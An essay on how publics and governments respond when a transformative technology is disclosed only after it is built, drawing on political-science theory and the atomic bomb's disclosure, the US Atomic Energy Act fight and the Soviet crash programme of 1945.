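# How publics and governments respond when a transformative technology is disclosed after the fact

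## What counts as a fait accompli, and how shocks turn into rules

A fait accompli is something already done when others learn of it, so they can respond to it but not prevent it. Most technologies spread in public over years, which gives people who dislike them time to object. A few, though, existed before anyone outside the project knew. Americans learned of the atomic bomb in August 1945, after an American aircraft had dropped one on Hiroshima, and most approved. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and scientists and officials almost everywhere condemned him.

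Nobody had consulted either public, so secrecy alone cannot explain why the reactions differed. The amount of harm cannot explain it either, because the bomb had killed tens of thousands of people and still got the warmer reception, at least in the country that built it. The same puzzle has since come up with Sputnik (the first artificial satellite), the surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency, and, in 2026, AI models that companies had built but not released.

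### A thing already done

In international relations the term has a narrower sense. A state commits a fait accompli when it changes a situation by acting alone and leaves its rival to choose between accepting the change and confronting it to reverse the change. Coercion starts with a threat, so the rival can answer before anything has changed. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, and only thirteen cases in which a threat made a state hand over territory. Scholars also apply the term to seizures of things other than land, and often cite Gamal Abdel Nasser's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, which, as an essay in War on the Rocks points out, was neither gradual nor coercive.

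As with a seizure of land, the developer of a technology acts first, and everybody else then has to decide whether to undo the act. But the comparison is imperfect. States that attempt conquest today more often seize a small region and then try to avoid war, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of Altman's book *Taking Territory*. The loser may accept a small loss, but a transformative technology is not small. And unlike a seized island, the knowledge of how to build a bomb cannot be given back.

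The disclosure is when people outside the project learn that a technology exists or what it can do. Unlike an accident, a newly disclosed technology is the result of a decision, and it has usually worked as its makers intended. The inquiry that follows is therefore about who decided to build it and what gave them the right, rather than about what failed.

A fait accompli also differs from a gradual roll-out, such as that of the polygraph, or lie detector. The police officer John Larson tried his version on a real theft in 1921, newspapers loved it, and police forces and then employers took it up. In 1983 a US government assessment estimated that more than a million tests a year were used for hiring outside the federal government, but found only limited scientific evidence that the method worked. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* treats the polygraph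 as a technology that escaped oversight. Nobody hid it, though, so there was no single moment when the public found out.

A fait accompli contrasts most sharply with open debate before the fact. In the mid-1970s the Stanford biologist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists to halt research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until someone had assessed the risks. Most did so. In February 1975 participants at a conference at Asilomar in California extended the halt and proposed a scheme for containing the experiments, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned that scheme into guidelines for the research it funded.

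Asilomar was less public than its reputation suggests, since almost everyone in the room was a life scientist. The public became involved later, at the local level. On the evening the federal guidelines were announced, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, opened a hearing with the words "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake." A citizens' board then met twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. The city council passed its ordinance in February 1977, with inspections and a biohazards committee that the federal guidelines did not require. Throughout this process the people of Cambridge could still say no, an option that a fait accompli removes.

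### How disclosures differ

When a technology is disclosed only after it is finished, the defences available depend partly on who built it. A government at war can claim to act for its citizens and a company can point to its customers, but a scientist working alone has neither defence.

Who broke the news matters just as much. In a managed disclosure, the developer chooses the timing and wording and prepares the first documents, and so supplies most of the information available in the first days. If a leak, a journalist, an accident or a rival forces the disclosure instead, people learn about the technology and its concealment at the same time.

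Some technologies have already been used when they are disclosed, so their effects are a matter of record, whereas people can only argue about what an unused technology might do. Disclosed technologies also differ in whether they can be reversed. An agency can shut down a surveillance programme and a company can keep a model off the market, but nobody can reverse the gene edits a child was born with.

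Even when the public did not know about a technology, some people outside the project usually did. Ministers, legislators, allies or selected firms may have had months of warning. They can prepare, and they can vouch for the developer after the disclosure, but they may also have to answer for keeping the secret.

### Why developers hide things and later show them

The best-developed account of this choice concerns weapons. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, the political scientists Green and Long (2017) distinguish ordinary arms from clandestine ones. A new tank still works after the enemy has heard of it, but a technique for disabling missiles may not, because the enemy can repair the weakness it exploits. In the 1960s, the United States secretly became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Americans lost much of this ability and needed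 years to recover some of it. Secrecy protects the military value of such a capability but destroys its political value, because a weapon nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. This is the central joke of the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

When, then, do states reveal? Earlier scholarship saw few reasons for them ever to do so, a view that *Conceal or Reveal?* qualifies for long peacetime rivalries. In that article Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states more readily show a capability that they could duplicate by other means and that the adversary will probably struggle to counter. Their earlier essay gives an example at each end. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Washington published its intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio, since the method was hardly unique and the Soviet air-defence forces were slow to change anything. By contrast it kept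 silent about Canopy Wing, an alleged programme for disrupting Soviet command systems, which the Soviets could have defeated fairly cheaply. (The evidence for Canopy Wing comes from East German intelligence, so it is a weaker example than the airliner.)

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, observes that a state can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works, and that the display has several audiences, including voters at home, allies and the enemy. The United States seems to have done this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let Soviet intelligence see that stealth was real but fed it false details. After a partial disclosure like this, the public knows that a capability exists but cannot check the claims about it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discuss another problem, the risk that the technology spreads.

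Secrecy also keeps most of the developer's own government uninformed. Green and Long describe classified war games in which players must trust that secret programmes exist and work. One participant called these programmes "magic pixie dust". Officials who have encountered a capability only in this way will not have thought much about rules for it.

Scientists and companies have other reasons to disclose or conceal their work. Scientists may disclose because they want credit. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, but those who wanted the credit refused, according to Issues in Science and Technology. When some journals did withhold papers, the sudden absence of publications helped convince Soviet physicists that fission weapons were a serious prospect. A developer outside the military may also have a motive for concealment that Green and Long's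 theory doesn't rely on. If regulators would forbid the work, it is safest for the developer to tell them after finishing it.

### From attention to law

A disclosure gets attention almost by definition, and political scientists have studied whether attention leads to rules mainly through disasters. Their central term is the focusing event, a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 but defined it loosely. Thomas Birkland gave it a stricter definition in 1997, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his conditions. The event is sudden and rare, it does harm or points to future harm, the harm falls or could fall on a definable place or community, and policy makers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand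 how much attention an event will focus on a problem. The attacks of 11 September 2001 did focus attention, and they changed aviation security worldwide. COVID-19 fit the definition poorly because experts had expected a pandemic and it struck everywhere.

A disclosed technology fits some of these conditions better than others. It is sudden, and it can point to future harm without having done any. But the harm is often spread thinly over everyone, and in a managed disclosure some policy makers have already known about the technology for months. DeLeo and colleagues note that officials can shift the blame for a disaster from human failing to chance by claiming it was unforeseeable, though a developer who kept the technology secret can hardly blame chance.

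Kingdon's larger idea explains why some shocks change the law and others fade. He described three largely independent streams in politics: problems that demand attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and the political mood. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces this idea to the earlier "garbage can" theory, in which problems, solutions and decision makers move separately and meet unpredictably. When the streams join, they open a policy window, a short period in which the law can change. The wreck of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* opened one in 1989. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

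This model is discouraging for a secret technology. Outsiders cannot have drafted rules for something they had never heard of, so few proposals may be ready when the window opens, and those most likely to have one are the developer and the officials who knew about the technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) offers a more hopeful reading. It reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, and several of them contain the idea that a transformative technology briefly makes radical proposals respectable, although most of those proposals failed.

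Windows for policy change close because public interest fades, a pattern Anthony Downs described in 1972 as the issue-attention cycle. After an "alarmed discovery," the public wants something done, but its interest declines as it begins to see what the remedies would cost. His example was pollution, which had recently risen sharply on the American agenda. Birkland is less pessimistic, holding that an event can leave lasting institutions behind. Both accounts still imply a deadline. DeLeo and colleagues add research suggesting that single events tend not to open windows at all, and that experience with a problem has to accumulate first.

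David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that society can control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up.

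They did get cleaner, however, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* uses this and similar successes to argue that the dilemma is real but not absolute. Control has worked best where a new technology does harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, or where engineers can build precaution into a small number of facilities, as with nuclear reactors. It has worked worst where the mechanism is new or the technology is a broad, ill-defined capability. Collingridge himself proposed remedies, though Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma and skip them. One is to keep several technical options open so that society does not depend on any one of them.

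A fait accompli makes the dilemma worse because the early stage, when control is easy, passes in secret. At disclosure, outsiders may still know almost nothing about the harms, but the technology is already hard to control because it exists and people are committed to it. If it has not yet spread, some of that early stage may be left.

### Why some risks anger people

Some disclosures alarm people and others do not, and whether people chose the risk cannot by itself explain the difference. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that, for the same benefit, people accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards imposed on them. If choice were decisive, every fait accompli should cause an outcry, since nobody outside the project chose it.

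Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, report later studies in which people rated many hazards for riskiness and for qualities such as voluntariness, controllability and threat to future generations. Many of the ratings were correlated, and factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping correlated ratings, reduced them mainly to two factors: how much dread a hazard evokes and how well people think it is understood. Dread mattered most, and the more of it a hazard evoked, the more people wanted the hazard strictly regulated. Experts, by comparison, judged risk largely by expected deaths per year.

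The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows how much the two standards can differ. It caused no immediate deaths and few if any later ones, but it disrupted the whole American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people took it as information about trouble to come. People can likewise take a disclosure as a sign of what else may exist. Slovic and colleagues also cite a suggestion by the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky that people judge a new risk by what it resembles, so some of the fear of nuclear war may have carried over to nuclear power. These findings come from questionnaires, mostly about hazards that people had known for years, and they predict attitudes better than they predict political action.

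The consultant Peter Sandman turned such research into a working formula in which risk is hazard plus outrage. One of his examples was radon, a natural gas that in the 1980s almost certainly killed more Americans each year than all the toxic-waste sites on the federal clean-up list. Yet millions of people who never tested their homes for radon worried deeply about toxic waste. *Twelve Principal Outrage Components* (Sandman, 1991) lists pairs of qualities that make a risk feel safe or dangerous. A technology disclosed after the fact almost automatically has several of the dangerous ones, because it is coerced, exotic, controlled by others and the product of an unresponsive process. Other qualities vary from case to case, such as whether people find the technology fair, whether it offends their morals and whether they trust the source. The list is a practitioner's checklist and doesn't weight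 its items, but it suggests that two equally secret projects might be received differently because they share the qualities that come with secrecy and differ on the rest.

### Opinion, legitimacy and regulation

Accounts of how "society reacted" to a technology tend to conflate three things that can change independently: what people think of it, whether they accept the developer's right to have built it, and what the law then requires.

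Public opinion is the easiest response to measure and the easiest to overrate. Polls can show worry without backlash, which requires organised or widespread opposition. Legitimacy is the belief that those who built or control a technology had the right to do so. A person can want a new medicine and still think its maker had no right to test it in secret. Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas, two critics of risk research, argued in 1982 that disputes over risk are really about the legitimacy of the institutions that decide and the fair sharing of hazards and benefits, rather than risk itself. Slovic and colleagues, who report the argument, reply that it still helps policy to know how people think about risk. That is surely true, but if the critics are even partly right, a developer can win the argument about safety and still lose the more important one about legitimacy and fairness.

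Cambridge is the encouraging case. After passing its ordinance, the city became a centre of biotechnology nicknamed Genetown, and Issues in Science and Technology credits the public hearings with building the necessary trust. Harvard and MIT were already there, so the hearings don't fully explain the city's success, but strict rules plainly did not drive the research away.

Regulation does not reliably follow a technology's spread or a public shock. American courts have largely kept polygraph results out of evidence since a ruling in the 1920s, while employers went on to test millions of job applicants. School shootings in the United States seize public attention but, as DeLeo and colleagues note, seldom change the law. When a law does pass, it may only send more money to existing institutions. A government startled by a rival's technology may also skip rules and begin a crash programme,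 a hurried and heavily funded effort to build the same thing.

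## The atomic bomb announced to Americans, 1945 to 1946

Within hours of the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, American radio stations read out a statement by President Harry Truman. He announced that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb, an entirely new type of weapon, and would attack more targets if Japan did not surrender. Few listeners had heard of the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the bomb. Yet it employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and its plants and payroll were on the scale of the American car industry, according to the US Department of Energy's history of the project. Truman himself had received a detailed briefing only on 25 April, after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president.

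### A disclosure written in advance

In *The Smyth Report*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2017) traces the preparations to 1944. The project's leaders had begun to worry about the "Interim", their name for the time between the first use of the bomb and the laws and agreements that would govern it. They drafted legislation, studied international control and started a programme called "Publicity", which allowed for several contingencies, including an earlier end to the war.

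Arthur Page, a vice president of the telephone company AT&T and a founder of corporate public relations, wrote Truman's statement. The project also hired William Laurence, a reporter at the New York Times, to write articles in advance, and encouraged other newspapers to use them as sources or copy them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had learned at the Hanford plutonium works that reporters dug up a good deal when he gave them nothing, but tended to stop looking once they had even a small official story to file.

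Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, issued his own statement the same day about both the weapon and the secrecy. In *Stimson Press Release* (1945), he said that Roosevelt had personally ordered the secrecy and that only a few highly placed people knew the whole story. Members of Congress who asked about the project had accepted "in good faith" the War Department's answer that it could not explain. He also said that Germany had been trying to build the same weapon, so the only open question had been which nations would control it. Americans thus learned of the concealment, and a justification for it, from the people responsible.

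The longest of the prepared documents was an official history by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth recalled discussing the idea in autumn 1943 and receiving the assignment in March 1944, with no assurance that anyone would publish the result. He wrote a full draft first and cut the secrets later. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, then checked it paragraph by paragraph against written rules. The British disliked the plan but gave way. On the morning of 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Stimson, Groves and others put the arguments for and against publication to Truman. He approved it, and the War Department released the report on 12 August.

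The Smyth Report was meant both to inform citizens and to limit what else was disclosed. "The ultimate responsibility for our nation's policy rests on its citizens," Smyth wrote in his preface, and they needed information to exercise it. In his foreword, Groves wrote that the report contained everything national security allowed, and that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission would be "subject to severe penalties under the Espionage Act." He reasoned that total secrecy would fail because so many people knew something about the project, but that a clear boundary on what they could discuss might hold. Smyth found it curious that the report had the support of both those who wanted to tell the public as much as possible and those who wanted to tell it as little as possible.

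The Smyth Report disclosed little beyond basic physics. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, writes that censors removed the design work on the bomb, most of the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. The report gave only two paragraphs to Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources. Groves did ask for one addition, more names, because he feared that scientists who felt denied credit would reveal secrets when claiming it.

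The bombing was part of the disclosure, because it showed Japan and everyone else that the weapon worked. Officials had considered other ways of revealing it. Byun and Carson, in *Performative Violence and the Spectacular Debut of the Atomic Bomb*, document their discussions of advance warning, military targets and a demonstration away from people, and stress the value officials saw in a violent spectacle. Over lunch on 31 May 1945, an advisory group called the Interim Committee discussed a demonstration and rejected it. Its members worried that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area, and that the shock would be lost.

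### What Americans approved of

According to Gallup (2005), 85% of Americans interviewed between 10 and 15 August 1945 approved of "using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities" and 10% disapproved. Japan's offer to surrender reached Washington on 10 August, and the surrender followed on the 14th. Another Gallup page attributes the figures to a poll of 24 to 29 August, after the surrender. Either way, the poll missed the few days when Americans knew about the bomb but did not yet know that the war was ending.

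A yes-or-no question also hides a range of views. A *Fortune* survey released on 30 November offered four options (Jackson 1945, *The Quarter's Polls*). Only 4.5% thought the United States should not have used the bomb at all, and 13.8% would have dropped one on an unpopulated area first. A majority, 53.5%, endorsed what the government had done. Another 22.7% wished it had quickly used many more bombs before Japan could surrender.

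The press was at least as favourable. About ten of 595 newspaper editorials in 1945 (1.7%) opposed the use of the bomb, according to American Heritage's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?* (2026). The editorial writers had little information beyond what the project had supplied. But the Federal Council of Churches condemned the bombing as "morally indefensible", and the magazine *The Christian Century* ran an article headed "America's Atomic Atrocity" on 29 August.

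Some Americans must have approved of dropping a bomb they wished did not exist, because far more people regretted its discovery than opposed its use. In late August, 69% told Gallup that the bomb's development was a good thing. A poll released on 1 December found that 52% were glad it had been discovered and 34% wished nobody had ever discovered it. The two polls asked different questions, so they do not establish a decline.

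Views on who should control the bomb depended heavily on how the question was worded. In an October poll, 71% chose to keep "the secret" and 17% chose to put it under the United Nations Security Council, although 65% expected other nations to build bombs anyway. The National Opinion Research Center instead asked whether the country should rely for its defence on making better bombs than anyone else or on a world organisation that could stop all countries from using them. Respondents preferred the world organisation by 48% to 43%. People seem to have disliked giving something away more than they disliked international control. None of the atomic-bomb questions that Jackson reprints concerned whether soldiers or civilians should run the programme at home, the issue that Congress was about to fight over.

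Few Americans were thinking about the bomb. When Gallup asked in October 1945 for the country's most important problem in the coming year, 42% said jobs and 2% said control of the atomic bomb. National surveys in the summer of 1946 found similar detachment. Eberhart (1947) reports that 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb and that half said they were not at all worried about it. Most of the unworried did not deny the danger, but they had other things to do or thought the problem was someone else's responsibility. One person who knew that the bomb could destroy whole cities said, "I let the government worry about it." A third of the public could not say, even in general terms, what the United Nations was for.

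### The fight over the law

With the public so detached, a small number of organised people decided what the law would be, and the War Department had a head start. The Interim Committee had a draft bill in July 1945, before the bombing. Kenneth Royall, a War Department lawyer, and William Marbury, a private attorney, worked on it. The bill proposed a nine-member commission with a strong military presence and sweeping powers over research. On 3 October, Truman urged Congress to pass it, and it became known as the May-Johnson bill after its sponsors, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson.

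May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October. The witnesses included Groves and Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, the best-known physicists on the project, also found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer and the others had some misgivings. Many of their colleagues at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories did not. They had put up with military control during the war, and the bill would have extended it into peacetime, with up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaches of security. (The National WWII Museum gives the prison term as five years.)

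Leo Szilard, who in 1939 had asked physicists to keep quiet about fission, now went to Washington to lobby against secrecy. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, he and other project scientists called the single day of hearings a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion." Some even talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, according to Time's *The Atomic Age*. May gave way and held a second day of hearings on 18 October. In a petition, the Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists made perhaps their best argument, that the commission would be almost immune from criticism because its security rules could hide the decisions critics needed to see.

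The scientists founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small Washington office and one secretary. Their allies were much larger organisations, including the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions. The museum describes the public as generally on the scientists' side but cites no poll, and the October figures suggest that the public opposed their wish to share knowledge internationally. The scientists clearly had authority, because congressmen who knew no physics had to learn it from someone, and the people who had made the bomb could now say publicly that they had done so.

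In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan stalled the May-Johnson bill with a parliamentary manoeuvre, and by the end of the year Truman had withdrawn his support. Brien McMahon of Connecticut secured a special committee with himself as chairman and the physicist Edward Condon, an opponent of the bill, as its scientific adviser. Groves testified before this Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) on 28 November. On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill, which would put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge of the programme and give them custody of even finished weapons.

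Groves objected to nearly all of this in the new year. He thought the security provisions were weak and the military role too small, and he believed part-time posts would attract better commissioners. He won part of the argument. The Vandenberg amendment gave the War and Navy Departments a say through a Military Liaison Committee, and the final text also let the president order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August, just under a year after Hiroshima, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over on 1 January 1947.

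The difference between "military" and "civilian" control was somewhat less stark than the slogans suggested. May-Johnson also provided for a commission under civilian administrators, but its opponents feared the clauses that let the president appoint officers instead. The Act that passed in its place put civilians in charge but was just as secretive. It created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material for power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone produced it, inside or outside the government, until the commission released it. The scientists had revolted over ten-year prison terms in May-Johnson, but the Act allowed twenty years for passing on restricted data with intent to help a foreign nation, and a jury could recommend death if the intent was to injure the United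 States.

The museum nonetheless concludes that the scientists got the restrictions on sharing knowledge relaxed, which is hard to reconcile with those provisions. Secrecy was popular, and spying became news while the Senate was at work. The *Notes for Chapter Nine* of Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb* identify Groves as a possible source of a leak to a Washington columnist, who then reported that the Soviets were seeking atomic secrets. The scientists' groups also came under suspicion. Willie Higinbotham, who ran the federation's Washington office, met FBI agents every week in a coffee shop and briefed them on a sister organisation.

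Declassification went slowly. Groves asked Tolman for a policy in November 1945, and reviewers had released about 500 documents by the end of 1946, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, from the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. Many scientists outside the project considered that number insignificant.

### Radiation sickness and Hersey's "Hiroshima"

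The publicity planners had not prepared for radiation sickness. Project leaders had assumed that blast and fire would kill anyone close enough to receive a dangerous dose, so they were surprised when the Japanese reported people dying of radiation.

On 8 August the New York Times printed a scientist's claim that Hiroshima would stay radioactive for seventy years. The claim was wrong, and Groves dealt harshly with the scientist. Journalists' copies of the Smyth Report included a few extra sentences saying that a bomb exploding high in the air leaves little radioactivity on the ground. In late August, American papers carried accurate Japanese reports of radiation sickness. Groves denied them too, and pressed Oppenheimer into defending the bomb as not very radioactive. Wellerstein attributes the denials to fear that the news would create sympathy for the Japanese and turn people against the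 bomb. The Energy Department's history gives 70,000 immediate deaths at Hiroshima and a total of 140,000 by the end of the year, as people continued to die of radiation sickness.

Officials therefore seem to have been ignorant at first and to have become dishonest later. The historian Jimena Canales proposed in 2017 that the Smyth Report focused on physics so that readers would not associate the bomb with chemical weapons. Wellerstein, who knows the archive well, finds no evidence for this. The report was complete by 31 July, its author was a physicist, and basic physics was the easiest part to declassify. But the association would have been damaging. American Heritage reports a poll in which 85% of Americans favoured the atomic bombing, while half opposed using poison gas on the Japanese even if it saved American lives.

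On 31 August 1946 *The New Yorker* devoted a whole issue to John Hersey's "Hiroshima", which followed six survivors through the attack and its aftermath. It showed Americans what the people in the city had experienced, which the official documents had left out. It came out thirty days after Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, so it cannot have influenced the law.

The effect of Hersey's "Hiroshima" on public opinion is harder to establish than its reputation suggests. American Heritage credits it with a huge impact and reports that approval of the bombing halved within two years of the war, but it cites no poll, and Gallup's published series on the question has a gap between 1945 and 1990. There is better evidence that critics worried the government. Before Hersey's article appeared, Einstein had deplored the bombing on the front page of the New York Times, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic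 Scientists* had published a wartime report by Chicago scientists that opposed using the bomb without a demonstration. In 1947 Stimson answered the critics with an essay that defended the attack as "our least abhorrent choice." The writer Mary McCarthy complained that Hersey had treated the bomb like an earthquake and never asked who was responsible. If she was right, readers could pity the victims without changing their minds about the decision to use the bomb.

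### How far attitudes changed

Approval fell over the following decades, though comparisons are rough. Gallup changed its wording slightly and moved from face-to-face to telephone interviews, and Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) uses a different question, whether the bombing was justified. In 2025, unlike 2015, Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer, which a third of respondents chose.

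| Date | Pollster | In favour | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 1945 | Gallup | 85% | 10% |
| July 1990 | Gallup | 53% | 41% |
| July 2005 | Gallup | 57% | 38% |
| 2015 | Pew Research Center | 56% | 34% |
| June 2025 | Pew Research Center | 35% | 31% |

The political scientist Scott Sagan and his co-authors doubt that the decline reflects a moral change, the growth of a "nuclear taboo", as many scholars have argued. *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (Sagan and Sinclair, 2024) reports a survey that put the 1945 *Fortune* question to 2,000 Americans and then asked follow-up questions. At first, 36.7% said that the United States should not have used the bomb. When told that Japan still refused to surrender, fewer than half of this group chose to end the war and let Japan keep its government. Most people who preferred a demonstration accepted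 attacks on cities, nuclear or conventional, once they were told that the demonstration had failed. By the end, 41.3% of the whole sample had accepted a nuclear attack on at least one city, and over a quarter did not know what they wanted. Some people opposed the bombing for isolationist rather than moral reasons, because they thought the country should mind its own business.

An earlier experiment, conducted in July 2015, moved the dilemma to the present. Respondents read an invented news story in which Iran had attacked an American warship and the president had to choose between invading and dropping a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017), about 60% approved of killing two million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers. In the resulting article,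 *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) conclude that Americans have not developed a taboo against using nuclear weapons or killing civilians. However, when Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated a key question with variations in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, they found a strong belief that targeting civilians is wrong, and judged that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life.

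Sagan's work shows that present-day disapproval is easily changed, but it doesn't show that nothing has changed since 1945. Three-quarters of Americans chose an attack on cities without any prompting in 1945, while two-fifths did so in 2024 after a good deal of prompting. No one in 1945 challenged the people who approved. A follow-up question telling them that Japan was close to surrender, or describing radiation sickness, might have shown that their approval was easily changed too.

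### Victory and publicity

The usual explanation for why Americans accepted the bomb is that it won the war, and this is mostly right for the bombing itself. George Gallup wrote in September 1945 that "in the public's mind the atomic bomb hastened the end of the war". In the *Fortune* survey, just over half of respondents thought that Japan would otherwise have fought on for six months or more. Hatred of the enemy must also have contributed, since 56% regarded most Japanese people as naturally cruel and brutal. A majority also approved in the Iran experiment, which offered the same trade of foreign lives for American ones without any influence from Page or Laurence.

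However, believing that the bombs saved American lives by shortening the war is not enough to make people approve of their use. In 2005, 80% of Americans still believed this, but only 57% approved of using the bombs. Official publicity had also encouraged the belief in 1945. Stimson's statement, issued eight days before the war ended, described a weapon developed "to hasten the end of the war". Americans could have credited the surrender partly to the Soviet Union, which declared war on Japan on 8 August. Because the publicity linked the bomb to victory in advance, the polls cannot separate the effect of the bomb on public opinion from the effect of victory.

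It is even harder to explain why Americans accepted the secrecy, because it is harder to show that they did. Jackson's collection has no atomic-bomb question about whether the government had been right to hide the project from the public and most of Congress. There was little organised protest against the secrecy, which may mean that people thought it was legitimate in wartime, or only that they did not think about it.

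Victory in the war is the weakest explanation for the Atomic Energy Act. The War Department had just won the war when it asked for control of atomic energy, yet it lost to a movement that had only one secretary. Smyth argued in 1962 that the debate over civilian control would have been almost impossible if the government had released less information. He was defending his own report, but he had a point. Groves had told the project's scientists that they could discuss anything in the report, so in the autumn of 1945 they could talk about that part of their work without risking prison.

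## How other governments and publics answered the bomb, 1945 to 1963

Soviet leaders had known about the Manhattan Project for years, but Hiroshima still shocked them. Two weeks later Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. Britain had helped with the American project, but it lost access to American work in 1946 and secretly decided to build its own bomb. Neither government consulted its public. Mass protests began only in 1954, after an American hydrogen bomb test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

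### What Stalin knew before Hiroshima

Moscow's first good information about the bomb came from Britain. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists reported that a uranium bomb was feasible, perhaps within two or three years. A Soviet agent had passed the report to Moscow by October, according to the historian David Holloway in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). Soviet officials did not act on it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, suspected that the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into huge spending on work with no future, according to a KGB officer quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book.

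Stalin approved a small uranium project in 1942. His order, *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942, Wilson Center Digital Archive), gave the Academy of Sciences until April 1943 to report on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, later gave the Soviets the design of the American plutonium bomb. By July 1945 Beria had a report that the Americans would test it on July 10, with an expected yield of five kilotons. The test took place on July 16 and yielded about four times as much.

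Even so, the Soviet project stayed small. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked for 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, and Holloway estimates that the whole effort then employed at most about a thousand people.

Hiroshima may have changed Stalin's priorities because he had not known that the Americans planned to use the bomb on Japan. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Fuchs reported the plan in advance, but Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew. Soviet military planning fits Holloway's later view. Stalin was preparing to attack Japanese forces on 10 August, and after Hiroshima he brought the attack forward by two days because he feared the war would end before he could claim the territory his allies had promised him. If he had expected the bomb, he would presumably have hurried earlier.

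Stalin knew from espionage that a bomb was possible, but he learned from Hiroshima that it worked, that it was more destructive than his informants had predicted, and that the Americans would use it. He concluded that they would also use it to shape the peace. In Holloway's account, Stalin feared the American monopoly more than the bomb itself, and the obvious remedy was a Soviet bomb.

### The decree of 20 August 1945

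*Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), available in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, began the crash programme. It put all the work under a Special Committee of nine men, with Beria as chairman and Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa as the only physicists. A new body, the First Main Directorate, would run the laboratories and factories. The committee had its own account at the State Bank and decided how much money, labour and material the directorate needed, and the state planners had to supply it. No other organisation could interfere or even ask for information without special permission. The decree also covered uranium deposits in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries, and put Beria in charge of all foreign intelligence on the subject.

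Uranium was the most urgent problem, because the Soviet Union had barely looked for any. Most of the early supply came from Eastern Europe, mainly from deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, about 200,000 of them miners in Eastern Europe. The CIA's 1950 estimate was up to 460,000. In January 1946 Stalin had told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense, although the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

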